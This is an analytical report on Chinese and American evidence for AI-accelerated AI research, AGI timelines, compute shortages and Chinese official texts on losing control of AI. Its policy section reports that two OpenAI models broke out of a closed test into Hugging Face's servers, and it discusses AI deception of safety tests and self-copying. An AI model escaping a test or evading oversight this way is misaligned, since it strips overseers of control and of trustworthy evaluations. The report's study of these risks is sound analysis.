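Zhipu's clearest result is in inference, the process of running a finished model to answer requests. On 17 September 2026 Tang announced that AI had helped deploy GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese-made chips in two weeks and had roughly tripled the system's throughput, the amount of work it handles in a given time. 第一财经's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026) gives the figure as 3.2 times and reports that an agent running GLM-5.3 did most of the work.

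The hard part was telling the agent why something had gone wrong. A message that throughput had fallen by 20% didn't identify the faulty component, and a full test took hours. Tang's team therefore built tools to quickly answer narrower questions, such as whether a calculation was correct, where time was being spent and which option was faster under given conditions.

With these tools, the agent found that one part of the program was calculating the same quantity four times. It rewrote that part to run 1.71 times as fast, using an idea from other developers' code. In another case, it traced a delay in moving data between processors and cut the overhead from more than 30% to less than 1%.

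Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from RSI but that "the smallest loop" already existed, because the model had improved the system that runs it. People still set the goals, built the feedback and reviewed every high-risk change. Human work had moved from solving the problems to designing the tests, which means that the agent succeeded on problems for which people had already worked out what a good answer looks like.

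MiniMax has made broader claims with less detail. Qian reports that in February 2026 the company said AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution", an article by its researchers, describes how the M2.7 model could update its memory and build complex skills while running training experiments, then use that experience to improve its learning. The process it describes resembles RSI, but the article doesn't show how much the model improved or how much people helped.

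The most ambitious published experiment comes from the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII) and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, built a system that tries to improve three parts of AI development, namely the architecture of models, their training data and the algorithms that train them. Each round works as follows:

1. The system retrieves relevant lessons from research papers and from its own earlier attempts.
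2. A language model writes a new program and explains the idea behind it.
3. The system runs the program and scores it, after quick tests that reject obviously bad candidates.
4. A separate component reads the logs, works out what happened and stores the lesson for later rounds.

The architecture task was to design a form of linear attention. Standard attention compares every part of a text with every other part, so doubling the length quadruples the work. With linear attention the work only doubles, but quality is usually somewhat lower. People supplied about 150 notes from 100 papers and a human-designed baseline, DeltaNet. Over 1,773 rounds the system produced 1,350 candidates, of which 105 beat DeltaNet. The best beat it by 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain from recent human designs.

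About 8% of the candidates were therefore improvements. That is a respectable rate for original research, but the best score out of 1,350 is probably partly luck. If every candidate were exactly as good as DeltaNet and random variation typically moved a score by 0.3 points, the luckiest would still appear to win by about one point. Estimating how much of the 0.97-point gain is real requires knowing how noisy the tests were and retesting the winner.

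The gains elsewhere look larger. Better selection of training data raised average scores by 3.96 points and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by more than 18. New training algorithms beat a standard one by up to 11.67 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. But the set has only 30 problems, so that gain is three and a half more correct answers.

According to Qian, SII had already claimed in September 2025 that an AI system found more than 100 architectures in two days. The two announcements may partly describe the same work, since the numbers are similar. If they do, counting them as separate successes would exaggerate the evidence.

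### Why automating a task is not enough

AI can transform one part of research and still have a small effect on the whole. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in a research project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project now takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so it runs about 1.6 times as fast. In general,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how much faster that share becomes. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to estimate the benefit of faster processors. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would run less than 1.7 times as fast, because someone still has to choose the experiments, run them and interpret the results. MiniMax's 80% of new code therefore reveals little about how much faster its research has become.

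When AI speeds up research, the gains compound only if the models produced by that faster research speed it up again. If AI makes research 1.6 times as fast and then stops helping more, progress continues at 1.6 times the old rate. Three successive gains of that size would make research 1.6, then 2.6, then 4.1 times as fast as it was originally.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), greater participation by AI doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement, and a better component doesn't necessarily improve a system's ability to do research.

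Zhipu's fix for slow data transfer provides a one-time gain. If the delay took up 30% of the running time, removing it makes the system about 1.4 times as fast. The tripled throughput does help research indirectly, since the same chips can now run about three times as many agents, but this would become a self-improvement loop only if those agents kept finding improvements of comparable value. Zhipu's plan to turn each completed task into a training exercise for the next model is more promising, because that model could then inherit the skill as well as the faster software.

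ASI-Evolve lacks this last connection. It stores what it learns in a database but isn't designed to train a new version of the language model that proposes the experiments. A direct test would be to build a new research model with the discovered methods, give it the same task and computing budget as the old one, and see whether it makes better discoveries. Repeating the test over several generations would show whether the gains were growing or shrinking. The same test would be useful for Alibaba's Qwen experiment, in which the updated model scored higher on a general index, but there was not yet evidence that it was better at improving its successor.

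### Measurements at Anthropic

American evidence of a loop is stronger, though it also relies heavily on company data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines RSI as AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company is "not there yet". It reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that developers still had to check AI-written code line by line, so the amount of code overstates the gain.

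Anthropic also set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, AI abilities must be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automated research must plausibly be the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold.

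METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, then spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Its assessment makes Anthropic's August position look doubtful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the assessment's main figure, an estimate that Anthropic's models had improved on the company's combined benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

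According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated an overall speed-up of about twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed roughly 80% of it to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, also thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration has been crossed.

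Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the findings but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

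In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Their estimates may be too high, but even if they are accurate, the overall gain could be only twofold. By Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged would roughly double the speed of the whole.

Research that doubles in speed and then stays at that speed isn't compounding. METR found that AI's contribution was growing over time and saw no significant bottleneck to further progress, which makes a compounding loop more likely. However, people were still directing the work, and one year of scores is a short period for distinguishing a lasting acceleration from a single large step. Zhipu, Alibaba and SII have reported results from individual projects, so their figures can't show whether Chinese laboratories as a whole are speeding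 up in the same way.

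## Timelines, compute and the aim of leading or catching up

When AGI will arrive, when superintelligence will arrive and who will build them first are separate questions. A Chinese executive can expect AGI within five years and still think an American company will get there first. News reports often conflate these questions, which makes doubt about China's chances look like doubt about the technology.

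### Chinese forecasts of AGI

Few Chinese leaders have named a year. In July 2024, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said of AGI that "it may take two years, five years or even 10 years", in The Star's translation, which gives a range of 2026 to 2034. Two months earlier, Robin Li of Baidu had said AGI was more than ten years away, which put his earliest date at roughly the end of Liang's range. Both spoke before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and their statements are not a good guide to what they think now.

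Liang avoided giving a year for AGI in the leaked transcript of May 2026, which DeepSeek has not confirmed. When an investor asked how much longer AGI would take, he replied, in the Chinese text on the financial site Gelonghui, that China could match foreign companies at the current kind of AI within a year or two, perhaps even in 2026. He said this would not be AGI, which should at least be able to keep learning. Another investor asked when a breakthrough in continual learning would come. In The Low Down's English version, Liang first said that few people work on the problem and that it needs research. He later added that nobody in the world had yet found a method that worked well.

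Zhang Peng of Zhipu also described what remained to be done without saying how long it would take. 红网's *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能* (2026) reports a speech he gave in Changsha on 9 November 2026, in which he listed four tasks on the road to AGI:

- long, open-ended work that may have no standard answer, such as software development
- teams of agents that divide up work as people do
- complete self-training, in which computing power becomes "fuel" for the AI's own evolution
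- safety, with superintelligence (超级智能) and "superalignment" advancing together

Superintelligence appears here as part of the work leading to AGI, the reverse of Wu's order. This order fits Zhipu's five levels, where surpassing humans was the top level of AGI.

### What Zhang Peng said about 2030

Zhang's best-known forecast comes from a Reuters story of 30 September 2025, six days after Wu's speech in Hangzhou. Free Malaysia Today's headline, *China’s Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025), is a fair inference from his remarks but firmer than what he said. Zhang said the concept was too vague to tie to a particular timeline. He thought reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean "surpassing humans in one or several aspects", while "likely still falling far short in many areas".

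Reuters misleads in the other direction when it opens by saying that superintelligence may be available by 2030 but will probably surpass humans only in some respects. An AI like that wouldn't be a superintelligence in the usual sense, since chess programs have been better than humans at chess for decades.

Zhang's remark is also a forecast about AGI, but he didn't define the term, so he might have expected AGI by 2030 or doubted it. If AI is still far short of people in many areas then, it may not match them across most cognitive tasks, which is one definition of AGI. It could still count as AGI if the test is an average score.

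His colleague Tang Jie has used "superintelligence" in a similarly weak sense. In a January 2026 talk that ChinaTalk translated, Tang said that computers can store more than people, write more complex programs and search faster. He suggested that combining these abilities might produce "superintelligence", which he described as perhaps exceeding human capabilities "in certain areas", a standard that some existing systems already meet.

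### American forecasts

For contrast, Reuters cited Sam Altman's prediction a week earlier that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. The Standard's version, *Chinas Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*, also mentions Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investor SoftBank, who had speculated that it could exist by 2035. Altman's prediction doesn't contradict Zhang's view of what was likely, because Altman said only that superintelligence could arrive in that time. He made a stronger claim in December 2025, when he said OpenAI was almost certain to build it within a decade, which would be by the end of 2035.

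OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 covers only one kind of work, and OpenAI could reach it with a system that was poor at many other things. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a broader forecast in February 2025, after a summit in Paris. He said AI comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030.

Some prominent people in the United States expect a longer wait. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence guessed that AI that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, was five to twenty years away. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers from many countries. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers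 by 2047.

| Speaker | Date | What the forecast is about | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, Baidu | May 2024 | AGI | more than ten years away |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | July 2024 | AGI | two, five or even ten years |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | September 2025 | human level or above by 2030 | ahead in some respects, far behind in many |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | November 2025 | surpassing humans | far in the future |
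| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2025 | a "country" of highly intelligent AI | possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2025 | superintelligence | could come by the end of the decade |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | AI that learns like a person, then surpasses people | five to twenty years |

The American executives who give dates are on average more confident than their Chinese counterparts, but the ranges overlap a good deal. The range Liang gave in 2024 covers all of Amodei's, and Sutskever's extends well beyond it.

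### The AGI-Next summit

The best evidence of who Chinese researchers expect to lead in AI comes from AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked a panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese.

Lin Junyang of Alibaba called this a dangerous question. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20% and called even that very optimistic. Both English transcripts give 20%, but The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports "less than 20 percent", which makes Lin sound more pessimistic than he was.

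Lin's answer is about who will be in the lead in 2030, which is a separate question from whether AGI will exist by then. It doesn't mean he expected China to be far behind, since a Chinese company three months behind an American one would still not be the leader. In Geopolitechs' translation, he said he could accept not being the best in the world if Qwen's models solved real problems.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful and thought the probability was quite high, though he gave no number. The Decoder says that he cited three to five years as a realistic time for China to catch up, but that period came from the moderator's question. Yao was optimistic because Chinese companies had quickly copied and then improved on foreign products such as electric vehicles. He thought China would have to overcome its shortages of chips, paying business customers and risk-takers before it could lead.

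Earlier in the discussion, Li had asked Yao which company was most likely to lead if a new paradigm appeared by 2027, and Yao chose OpenAI. His two answers are compatible if a Chinese company can become the leader by making better use of someone else's discovery. They would be harder to reconcile if the discovery led quickly to AGI, because there might be little time to copy it.

In his own talk, Tang warned against reading too much into the success of Chinese open models. He said the gap with the United States "might still be widening", because most of the leading American models are closed. Geopolitechs' summary says more mildly that the gap may not have narrowed. Tang had good reason to distrust rankings of open models, since they leave out much of what American companies can do, but he gave no measurement showing that the gap was growing. On the panel he was more positive, pointing to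 younger researchers who would take risks and to an improving business environment.

### How much a shortage of compute matters

Lin estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. He also thought American companies put a huge share of theirs into research on next-generation models, while Chinese companies used up most of theirs serving customers. Zhipu later took a firmer line on this trade-off, saying it "would not pursue short-term monetization from AI applications", according to Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* (2026).

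In the transcript, Liang similarly described China as one to two years behind while using a twentieth of America's computing power. Zhang's Yicai article *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes him from meeting minutes as saying that the biggest gap "lies in resources".

A twentyfold shortage and a lag of one or two years may seem an odd combination, but it makes sense if computing power is growing fast. Suppose that a model's ability depends only on the computing power behind it, and that both countries' supply grows at the same rate. Then

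lag in years = log(R) ÷ log(g)

where R is how many times more computing power the leader has and g is the yearly growth factor. Li Guangmi told the panel that compute at leading model companies grows about tenfold a year. With R = 20 and g = 10, the lag is 1.3 years. If g is only 3.75, the combined growth in hardware and spending that Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* assumes, the lag is 2.3 years. Lin's range of 10 to 100 gives one to two years at tenfold growth.

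These figures are close to Liang's, though the assumptions are crude. More efficient training would shorten the lag, and slower growth in Chinese compute would lengthen it. For example, if American compute grew tenfold a year while Chinese compute grew fivefold, a ratio of 20 would become 80 in two years.

### What money can buy

DeepSeek's first outside fundraising shows how much chips, as well as money, limit Chinese companies. Jiang and Chen report that it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan. Liang told investors that even if he spent all 50 billion, DeepSeek couldn't train a model as large as the biggest American ones.

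Liang estimated that those models use about 800 billion parameters for each piece of text they process, compared with tens of billions in China. American companies don't publish this number, so his estimate is hard to check. To train a model of that size, he thought DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, plus more for the research beforehand. Huawei had offered it 16,000, or 8% of the number it would need. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's older H-series chips in total. Liang said he would gladly spend all the money within six months, but that nobody could buy chips that fast.

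Alibaba's capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2026 was 67.7 billion yuan (about 10 billion dollars), or about 40 billion dollars a year at that rate. In October 2025, Amazon told investors to expect about 125 billion dollars of capital expenditure for that year, some of it for warehouses and delivery. Alibaba was therefore spending at about a third of Amazon's 2025 rate.

That is a much smaller gap than Lin's 10 to 100 times. They differ partly because American companies started earlier and partly because money buys less computing power in China. Liang said four Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip and arrive two years later. He was willing to pay twice as much for the same performance. At that price, a Chinese company that spends a third as much as an American one gets a sixth of the computing power.

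### Chip controls and the date of AGI

American export controls are the main reason for these shortages. Alvin Wang Graylin describes the effects in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues), based on his visits to Chinese AI companies at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. Practitioners repeatedly told him that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese laboratories therefore still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia-class hardware in other countries. They also spent engineering time adapting models to Chinese chips.

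Zhang Peng, however, said in Changsha that Zhipu now trained and ran its models entirely on very large Chinese clusters. Both accounts could be true, since Graylin was describing the industry as a whole. Huawei links thousands of weaker chips into one system, with 8,192 in its newest design. Graylin thinks this works for training but does much less to lower the cost of running a model for users.

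He concludes that the controls do hurt Chinese companies, which have not fully got around them at the frontier. But he thinks the companies have now adapted to the shortage, so tighter controls would achieve less.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end are fairly consistent. Graylin cites projections from the US Congress that China will make chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200 in 2028. His Chinese contacts thought China was about five years away from having usable domestic machines for making the most advanced chips. Liang expected production to limit Chinese AI until 2028 and was optimistic that this limit would be gone after five years.

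The date of AGI therefore affects who is likely to build it first. If AGI comes by 2028, Chinese companies will still be short of chips. If it takes until the mid-2030s, they may have had several years of adequate supply. The shortage limited Liang's aims. He wanted to cut the lag to six months or even three, and to overtake American companies in a few chosen areas. He said that overtaking them across the board was unrealistic while they had so much more computing power.

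### Why some Chinese forecasts are longer

The chip shortage seems a poor explanation for Chinese caution about AGI, because a shortage in China can delay only Chinese AGI. If Robin Li thought in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away anywhere, his forecast also covered American companies and their chips. And if Liang is right that China is one to two years behind, that lag is too short to explain a difference of five or ten years between forecasts.

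Liang also didn't think that a lack of chips was the obstacle to AGI. He compared research on continual learning to drawing lottery tickets, because anyone can try and nobody knows who will win. This research needs ideas and very few chips. He did say that a shortage of computing power means fewer experiments and so less experienced researchers, which could slow progress. But Sutskever, who has much easier access to American chips, gave a long and uncertain timeline for much the same ability, which makes it more likely that Liang's caution is an honest technical judgement.

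Definitions have a larger effect on predicted dates. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". This is an easier standard than superintelligence, so it should produce earlier dates. But if "human work" includes physical labour, the standard becomes much harder to meet, which could make the dates later.

In the AI Impacts survey, two differently worded questions about nearly the same ability produced forecasts 69 years apart. Researchers gave 2047 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming workers at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Chinese and American executives' forecasts differ by much less, and most of the executives didn't say exactly what they were forecasting.

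## How the Chinese government and Communist Party speak of AGI and superintelligence

Chinese executives have been cautious about naming a year for AGI, and the central government hasn't named one. Its documents seldom mention AGI or superintelligence, and how much authority a mention carries depends on who wrote it. Officials at every level have to follow what Xi Jinping says. A five-year plan sets priorities for ministries and provinces, and the State Council tells them how to carry these out. A regulator's guidance covers only its own field, and an article in a Party journal may show only what its editors consider acceptable to print.

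In rough order of authority, the main texts of 2025 and 2026 are:

| Text | Date | Who issued or wrote it | Key wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in Shanghai | July 2026 | Xi Jinping | AI must be "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | National People's Congress | 通用人工智能, as something to explore |
| AI Plus initiative | August 2025 | State Council | 人工智能+, "AI Plus" |
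| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2025, updated September 2026 | cyberspace regulator | "leaps in intelligence" |
| Article on AI risks | September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | 人工智能, "AI" |
| Article in the journal *Qiushi* | November 2026 | 青原, probably a pen name | 智能爆发, "intelligence explosion" |

### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

AI Plus is a programme to spread the use of AI across the economy, from factories and laboratories to shops and government offices. The State Council's adoption targets were for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. AGI doesn't drive the policy, since a province could meet both targets with systems far less capable than a person.

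Officials also describe success in terms of adoption. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, from August 2026, reports that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers use AI and that the country has more than 600 million generative AI users.

The problems officials expect from AI Plus are similarly practical. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* describes opinions that the State Council issued on 24 October 2026 to keep the programme "employment-friendly". Under these opinions, provinces should introduce AI first in dangerous or hard-to-fill jobs, move cautiously in industries that employ many people, and assess the risk to jobs before approving large projects. Around the same time, social media users threatened to boycott the chilli-sauce maker Lao Gan Ma over a claim, which the company denied, that AI had cut its quality inspectors from 600 to 48. Retraining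 and notice periods are sensible measures for inspectors who lose their jobs to a camera system, but they would help much less if AI matched people at most cognitive tasks, because retraining works only if there are other jobs that AI can't do.

However, a policy that doesn't mention AGI can still fund research on it. Qian reports that state-backed laboratories interpret AI Plus creatively to justify work aimed at AGI, including research on agents and AI for science. The policy's wording is therefore better evidence of what the State Council wants than of what the laboratories do with its support.

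The Five-Year Plan goes further than AI Plus, but only in one clause. In the translation Qian quotes, the government will encourage innovation in multimodal, agentic and embodied AI and in swarm intelligence, where many agents work together, and will "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" (通用人工智能). The next sentence is about general-purpose large models (通用大模型), which should advance alongside industry-specific models and improve through use.

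The verb "explore" supports Qian's reading of 通用人工智能 here as AGI. Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models, so exploring pathways to 通用人工智能 most likely refers to something that doesn't exist yet. But the planners left the term undefined, and it could mean either a human-level machine or a system that is much more flexible and reliable than the models of 2026 but still less capable than people.

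"Explore" is also a weak commitment. The clause contains no deadline or measurable target. Qian, who calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", notes that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

She also thinks scientists helped put the idea there. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, who argues that AGI must be able to perceive and act in the physical world, briefed a Politburo study session that Xi chaired. The plan's pairing of general-purpose and industry-specific models resembles an idea Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory put forward in 2024, and its term "swarm intelligence" resembles wording in a speech on AGI by the Tsinghua scientist Zhang Yaqin. The briefing is good evidence that China's leaders have heard a demanding account of AGI. The similar wording is weaker evidence of influence, because engineers had used terms such as "swarm intelligence" for decades.

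Party writers can cite the plan without discussing AGI. In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), a sister journal of *Qiushi*, published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?"), a set of essays by three scholars. Yang Jianlei opens the first essay with the plan's passage on AI Plus. He argues that AI is a tool of production in the Marxist sense, an extension of human ability with no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own. He writes that people do not really want to develop another "mind" (心智) independent of humanity. He thinks that fear of machines replacing people comes from misunderstanding the technology and could lead to strategic mistakes.

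Yang's argument supports a policy of deploying AI, but it does little to show that AI will stay under control, because a system doesn't need consciousness to outperform people or to do something its makers didn't intend.

### Losing control of AI

In the 2025 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document it updates every year, China's cyberspace regulator wrote that AI might one day undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence". The regulator added that AI could then acquire resources on its own, copy itself and become self-aware, and might end up "competing with humanity for control" (quoted in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, 2026).

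The quoted passage doesn't use the word "superintelligence", but an AI that could compete with humanity for control would need to match or exceed people at planning and much else. The framework is guidance, not law, so the passage doesn't oblige companies to prevent such a leap. But the idea that AI could escape human control appeared in a Chinese government document by 2025, so it isn't a purely American worry.

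In its update of 14 September 2026, the regulator discussed nearer-term abilities, saying AI was getting better at doing tasks for people, interacting with the physical world and deceiving. Deception matters for control because a safety test is useful only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in use.

In his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to guard against misuse of AI and to keep it "always under human control". Zhang Hongshi's People's Daily article *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) quotes the original Chinese. Xi also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI, which Mint interprets as a veiled criticism of American limits on chip exports.

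"Under human control" can mean that people must be able to stop a machine that acts against their wishes, but it can also mean that the authorities must be able to stop people from misusing one. Xi mentioned misuse just before he spoke of human control, so he probably had both in mind. Zhang, who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, reads him this way and lists both systems that run out of control and malicious use. For high-risk systems, Zhang wants close monitoring, audits of recorded activity and a person who can step in.

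The website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, addressed more familiar problems in its first commentary on the speech. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) takes its title from Xi's comparison of AI to a legendary fast horse that should run both quickly and steadily. The commentator's examples of unsteadiness are biased algorithms, feeds that show people only one point of view, and abuse of data. The commentator also writes that stability without speed is stagnation, so Xi's remark is a poor basis for expecting China to slow down.

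Five days later, the same website published an article about an actual loss of control, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?") (Zhong Yan, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while looking for material about the test. The article opens by saying that something people had long feared had finally happened.

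Zhong explains the danger with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns more and more of the Earth's land, materials and energy into paperclips. It has no malice toward people, but they and their needs are in its way. This answers Yang's argument from the previous month. Zhong adds that even if every sentence an AI produces is safe, the whole task may not be, since the AI can combine hundreds of small steps in a way its designers never imagined.

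The last point matters for China's regulations. According to Mint, officials require chatbots to repeat the Party's positions and avoid disrupting social stability, and companies have had to learn to control what their models write. An agent could follow all of these rules and still break into a server.

Zhong uses 通用人工智能 once, when reporting Elon Musk's view that AI might escape human control after reaching it. The term must mean more than a model with many uses here, because Musk was talking about something AI had yet to achieve. Zhong also gives the opposing view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks people project their own behaviour onto machines. But Zhong concludes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction.

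He or she puts much of the blame on the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety, and criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation. An agent that breaks out of a test because doing so helps it finish the task is also a technical problem, and a Chinese laboratory that trained a similar agent could have the same accident, though blaming American policy is convenient for a Party website.

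### Superintelligence in the Party press

The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, had used the term 超级人工智能 (superintelligence) in a headline in January 2026. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") is a conversation between Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators, and Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Peng began with people's enthusiasm for 通用人工智能 (AGI) and then turned to 超级人工智能, so he clearly used the two terms for different things. 超级人工智能 is also Wu's term for ASI.

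Zeng makes his case in more detail in a repost of the interview by 彭 and 曾 (2026). Developers commonly train models with human feedback, where people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Zeng thought this would very likely fail with superintelligence. One reason to agree is that people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. He hoped that a superintelligence would develop moral intuition, empathy and concern for others by itself instead of following values that people had put into it. However, he doesn't explain how anyone could check whether its empathy was real.

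Peng said that some developed countries were developing superintelligence at full speed. Zeng replied that building the first superintelligence might not require international cooperation, but making it safe for everyone would. He said he would rather slow down slightly and get the safety foundations right than rush humanity into a disaster it couldn't undo.

In February, China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, published excerpts from an interview with Zeng in its opinion section as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". State media therefore published a Chinese scientist's case for a slower pace months before American executives made theirs. Zeng was speaking as a researcher, though, and publishing his opinions didn't make them policy.

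### The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion

*Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth") is the journal in which the Party's Central Committee explains its theory and policy. On 16 November 2026 it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The article says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could even create "major safety risks that threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存的重大安全风险).

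The byline is 青原 (Qing Yuan), which is probably a pen name. *Qiushi* has used pen names in other articles on AI. In July it ran *让技术永远成为人的工具* (2026) ("Let technology always be a human tool") under the name Wen Ping, which the China newsletter Sinocism identifies as a pen name. Other articles name the author and the institution. For example, Yu Xiaohui (2026) wrote *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* as head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. A pen name makes the warning harder to assess, because readers can't tell which official or department, if any, backs it.

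Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative publication, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). The post also acknowledges that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view, not as a reflection of any policy change, and notes that the article's author doesn't call for slowing down.

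Sheehan's judgement is about where the warning appeared as well as how it was worded. The cyberspace regulator had already written of AI competing with humanity for control, which is not far from a threat to human survival. But in November a similar warning appeared in a journal read by the people who run the Party.

jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. On that reading, the author would be describing rapid progress in AI, not necessarily I. J. Good's chain of machines that design better machines. Other parts of the article fit Good's meaning better. The author calls AI a technology capable of "autonomous iteration" (自主迭代) and writes that advanced agents have begun to show continuous "self-evolution" (自我进化). The looser translation changes how AI would become dangerous, but the article warns about human survival under either reading.

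The sentence comes near the end of a long paragraph about risks that cross borders. Earlier in the paragraph, the author discusses forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems in several cities, and weapons that choose their own targets. The author concludes that no country can manage these dangers alone. The article then covers what China wants from other governments, including a stronger role for the United Nations, support for the World AI Cooperation Organization that China launched in Shanghai in 2026, and an end to unilateral export controls.

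The warning therefore helps China's diplomatic case, so it should be treated with some caution as a sign of private alarm. But China had been making that case for years, mainly using deepfakes and the gap between rich and poor countries as examples, and the author could have left out human extinction without weakening the argument much. The article is good evidence that Party editors now consider the subject respectable, but much weaker evidence that the leadership is planning around it.

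### What security officials put first

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published his own list of AI's dangers two months earlier. His article appeared on 13 September 2026 in *中国网信*, a magazine of the cyberspace regulator. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* gives his six risks in order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and threaten the political system.
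2. AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more automatic. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of this change.
3. Careless users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. Countries that lead in AI use export controls, technical standards and closed models to hold others back.
5. AI develops faster than laws and social institutions can adapt.
6. AI changes warfare, as it had in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

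In most of these cases the threat comes from people or governments who use AI, and none of the six involves a machine with its own goals. Catherine Thorbecke points out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen doesn't mention human extinction. In her summary, Beijing fears that people will use AI to tear society apart before any rogue agent can.

That describes Chen's article fairly but is too broad as a description of the Chinese government, because different parts of it evidently work on different dangers. A minister whose job is to protect the political system will put threats to that system first. The day after Chen's article appeared, the cyberspace regulator published the framework update that mentions deception by AI.

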